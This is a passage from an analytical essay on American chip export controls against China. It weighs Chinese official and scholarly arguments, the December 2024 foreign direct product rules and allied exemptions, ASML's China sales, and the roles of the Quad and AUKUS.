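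Many of these models relied heavily on American hardware, so their success doesn't show that the chip controls don't matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, said it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits of 2022. Other Chinese developers have rented computing power abroad. The models show that Chinese developers use limited computing power well, but not that they can do without American chips. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese processors at a competitive cost would be better evidence of that.

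This evidence gives reasonable support to Huang Renwei and Li Daokui's argument that the controls encouraged Chinese suppliers. Tu's stronger claim, that escalation makes the controls less effective, is doubtful, because Chinese firms can become more self-reliant while staying well behind, and many supporters of the controls would count that as a success.

### Do coalitions harm their own members?

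The Chinese government says that American export controls hurt everyone in the supply chain. He Yongqian, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, said in June 2026 that the controls had seriously undermined the stability of the global chip industry, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026). A commentary in People's Daily (2025) said that American pressure on other countries to avoid Huawei's chips denied those countries the right to choose their own path in AI.

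Chinese scholars more often argue that the coalitions are weak. Zhao identifies disputes within the American chip industry, between the industry and the government, and between Washington and its allies. In *拜登政府对华技术地缘政治竞争*, Qin and Jiang (2023) conclude that a technology alliance against China lacks a realistic basis, partly because China's neighbours have limited capacity to take over its industries. *U.S. Technology Competition with China and China's Countermeasures*, by two Chinese economists, advises Beijing to improve relations with American allies, which assumes that those allies can still be won over. The scholarly argument is hard to reconcile with the official one, because if the members disagree too much to restrict their trade with China, the coalition can't be costing them much.

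#### The bargain of December 2024

The December 2024 controls on chipmaking tools show how Washington tries to get allies to take part. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes two new versions of the foreign direct product rule. One applied to sixteen Chinese entities central to China's self-reliance drive, including Huawei-linked factories, SMIC subsidiaries and a developer of high-bandwidth memory. The other applied to advanced chipmaking equipment more generally. Under these rules, a machine built entirely abroad could need an American licence if it contained even one chip made with American technology, and nearly all such machines contain at least one.

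Washington then exempted equipment shipped from some thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that had adopted comparable controls or were expected to. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore got no exemption. Under this offer, a government that restricts the same machines under its own law makes its own licensing decisions, while companies elsewhere need Washington's permission.

A country's companies still lose sales under an exemption, because their government must block similar sales itself to qualify. But where a government's own controls are looser, its companies can take orders that their American competitors must refuse. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, did very well during the first years of the controls. China's share of its system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to more than a third in 2024, as Chinese factories bought the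 older machines they could still get. Some of those sales were probably stockpiling and may not last. South Korea was in a worse position because Samsung and SK Hynix, which make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, could no longer sell it freely to China, though AI companies elsewhere wanted more than they could produce.

Beijing also causes part of the harm. Huanqiu reported MOFCOM's warning in May 2025 that anyone who carried out the American measures against Chinese AI chips could face liability under China's law against foreign sanctions. A multinational company may therefore break one country's law by obeying the other's. The company would be better off without the American measure, but the Chinese government chose the penalty.

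#### The Quad and AUKUS

The Quad restricts trade much less than its reputation in China suggests. At a summit in Tokyo in May 2022, its leaders issued principles for supply chains in critical technologies, agreed to cooperate on 5G suppliers and technical standards, and said they had mapped their combined strengths and weaknesses in semiconductors. They did not agree to stop selling anything to China. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands are also not members, and the group can't control the supply of advanced chips without them.

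The Quad members' economic ties with China limit how far they will go against it. *Australia and the Quad* (2022), a brief from the National University of Singapore, says that Australia's main worry, unlike the other members', is economic, because China could impose trade embargoes or send its students and tourists elsewhere. China had already put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020. But Australia had banned Huawei from its 5G network in 2018, so fear of retaliation does not always stop it from restricting Chinese technology. India has a border dispute with China, but it buys much of its electronics and machinery there and avoids formal alliances.

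Chinese officials often treat the Quad and AUKUS as parts of one plan. The Hindu reported in February 2022 that China's foreign ministry had equated the two, and that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, rejected the criticism. Zhang (2025), in *Perspectives from Chinese scholarship on India's role in the Quad*, notes the official claim that the United States is building an "Asian NATO".

Hu Fengsheng, a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, where Teng once edited a journal, was less alarmed. Wang's *How does China really view Aukus* describes an article Hu published in late 2021 in *World Affairs*, a magazine affiliated with the foreign ministry. Hu argued that AUKUS lacked the cohesion to become an Asian version of NATO, and that neither it nor the Quad could truly replicate the alliance.

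AUKUS is nevertheless the more serious technology coalition of the two. Collin Koh, an analyst in Singapore, told the German broadcaster DW in September 2021 that AUKUS would probably worry Beijing more, because its members are close allies and it has a strong focus on military technology. Besides nuclear-powered submarines for Australia, the three countries cooperate on AI, quantum technology, cyber capabilities and hypersonic weapons. In 2024 the United States relaxed its arms-export licensing for Britain and Australia. The pact has therefore widened both countries' access to American technology, the opposite of what *People's Daily* says such arrangements do.

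American technology policy may now depend less on standing groups like these. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe the second Trump administration as reordering its alliances around "America First" while making sanctions more systematic. They still see room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of AI weapons. NATO is a misleading comparison for chip controls because a military alliance needs many members willing to fight, while a chip embargo needs only the few governments whose companies make things nobody else can. A Dutch decision about ASML's machines, for example, can affect Chinese chipmakers more than anything the Quad has agreed.
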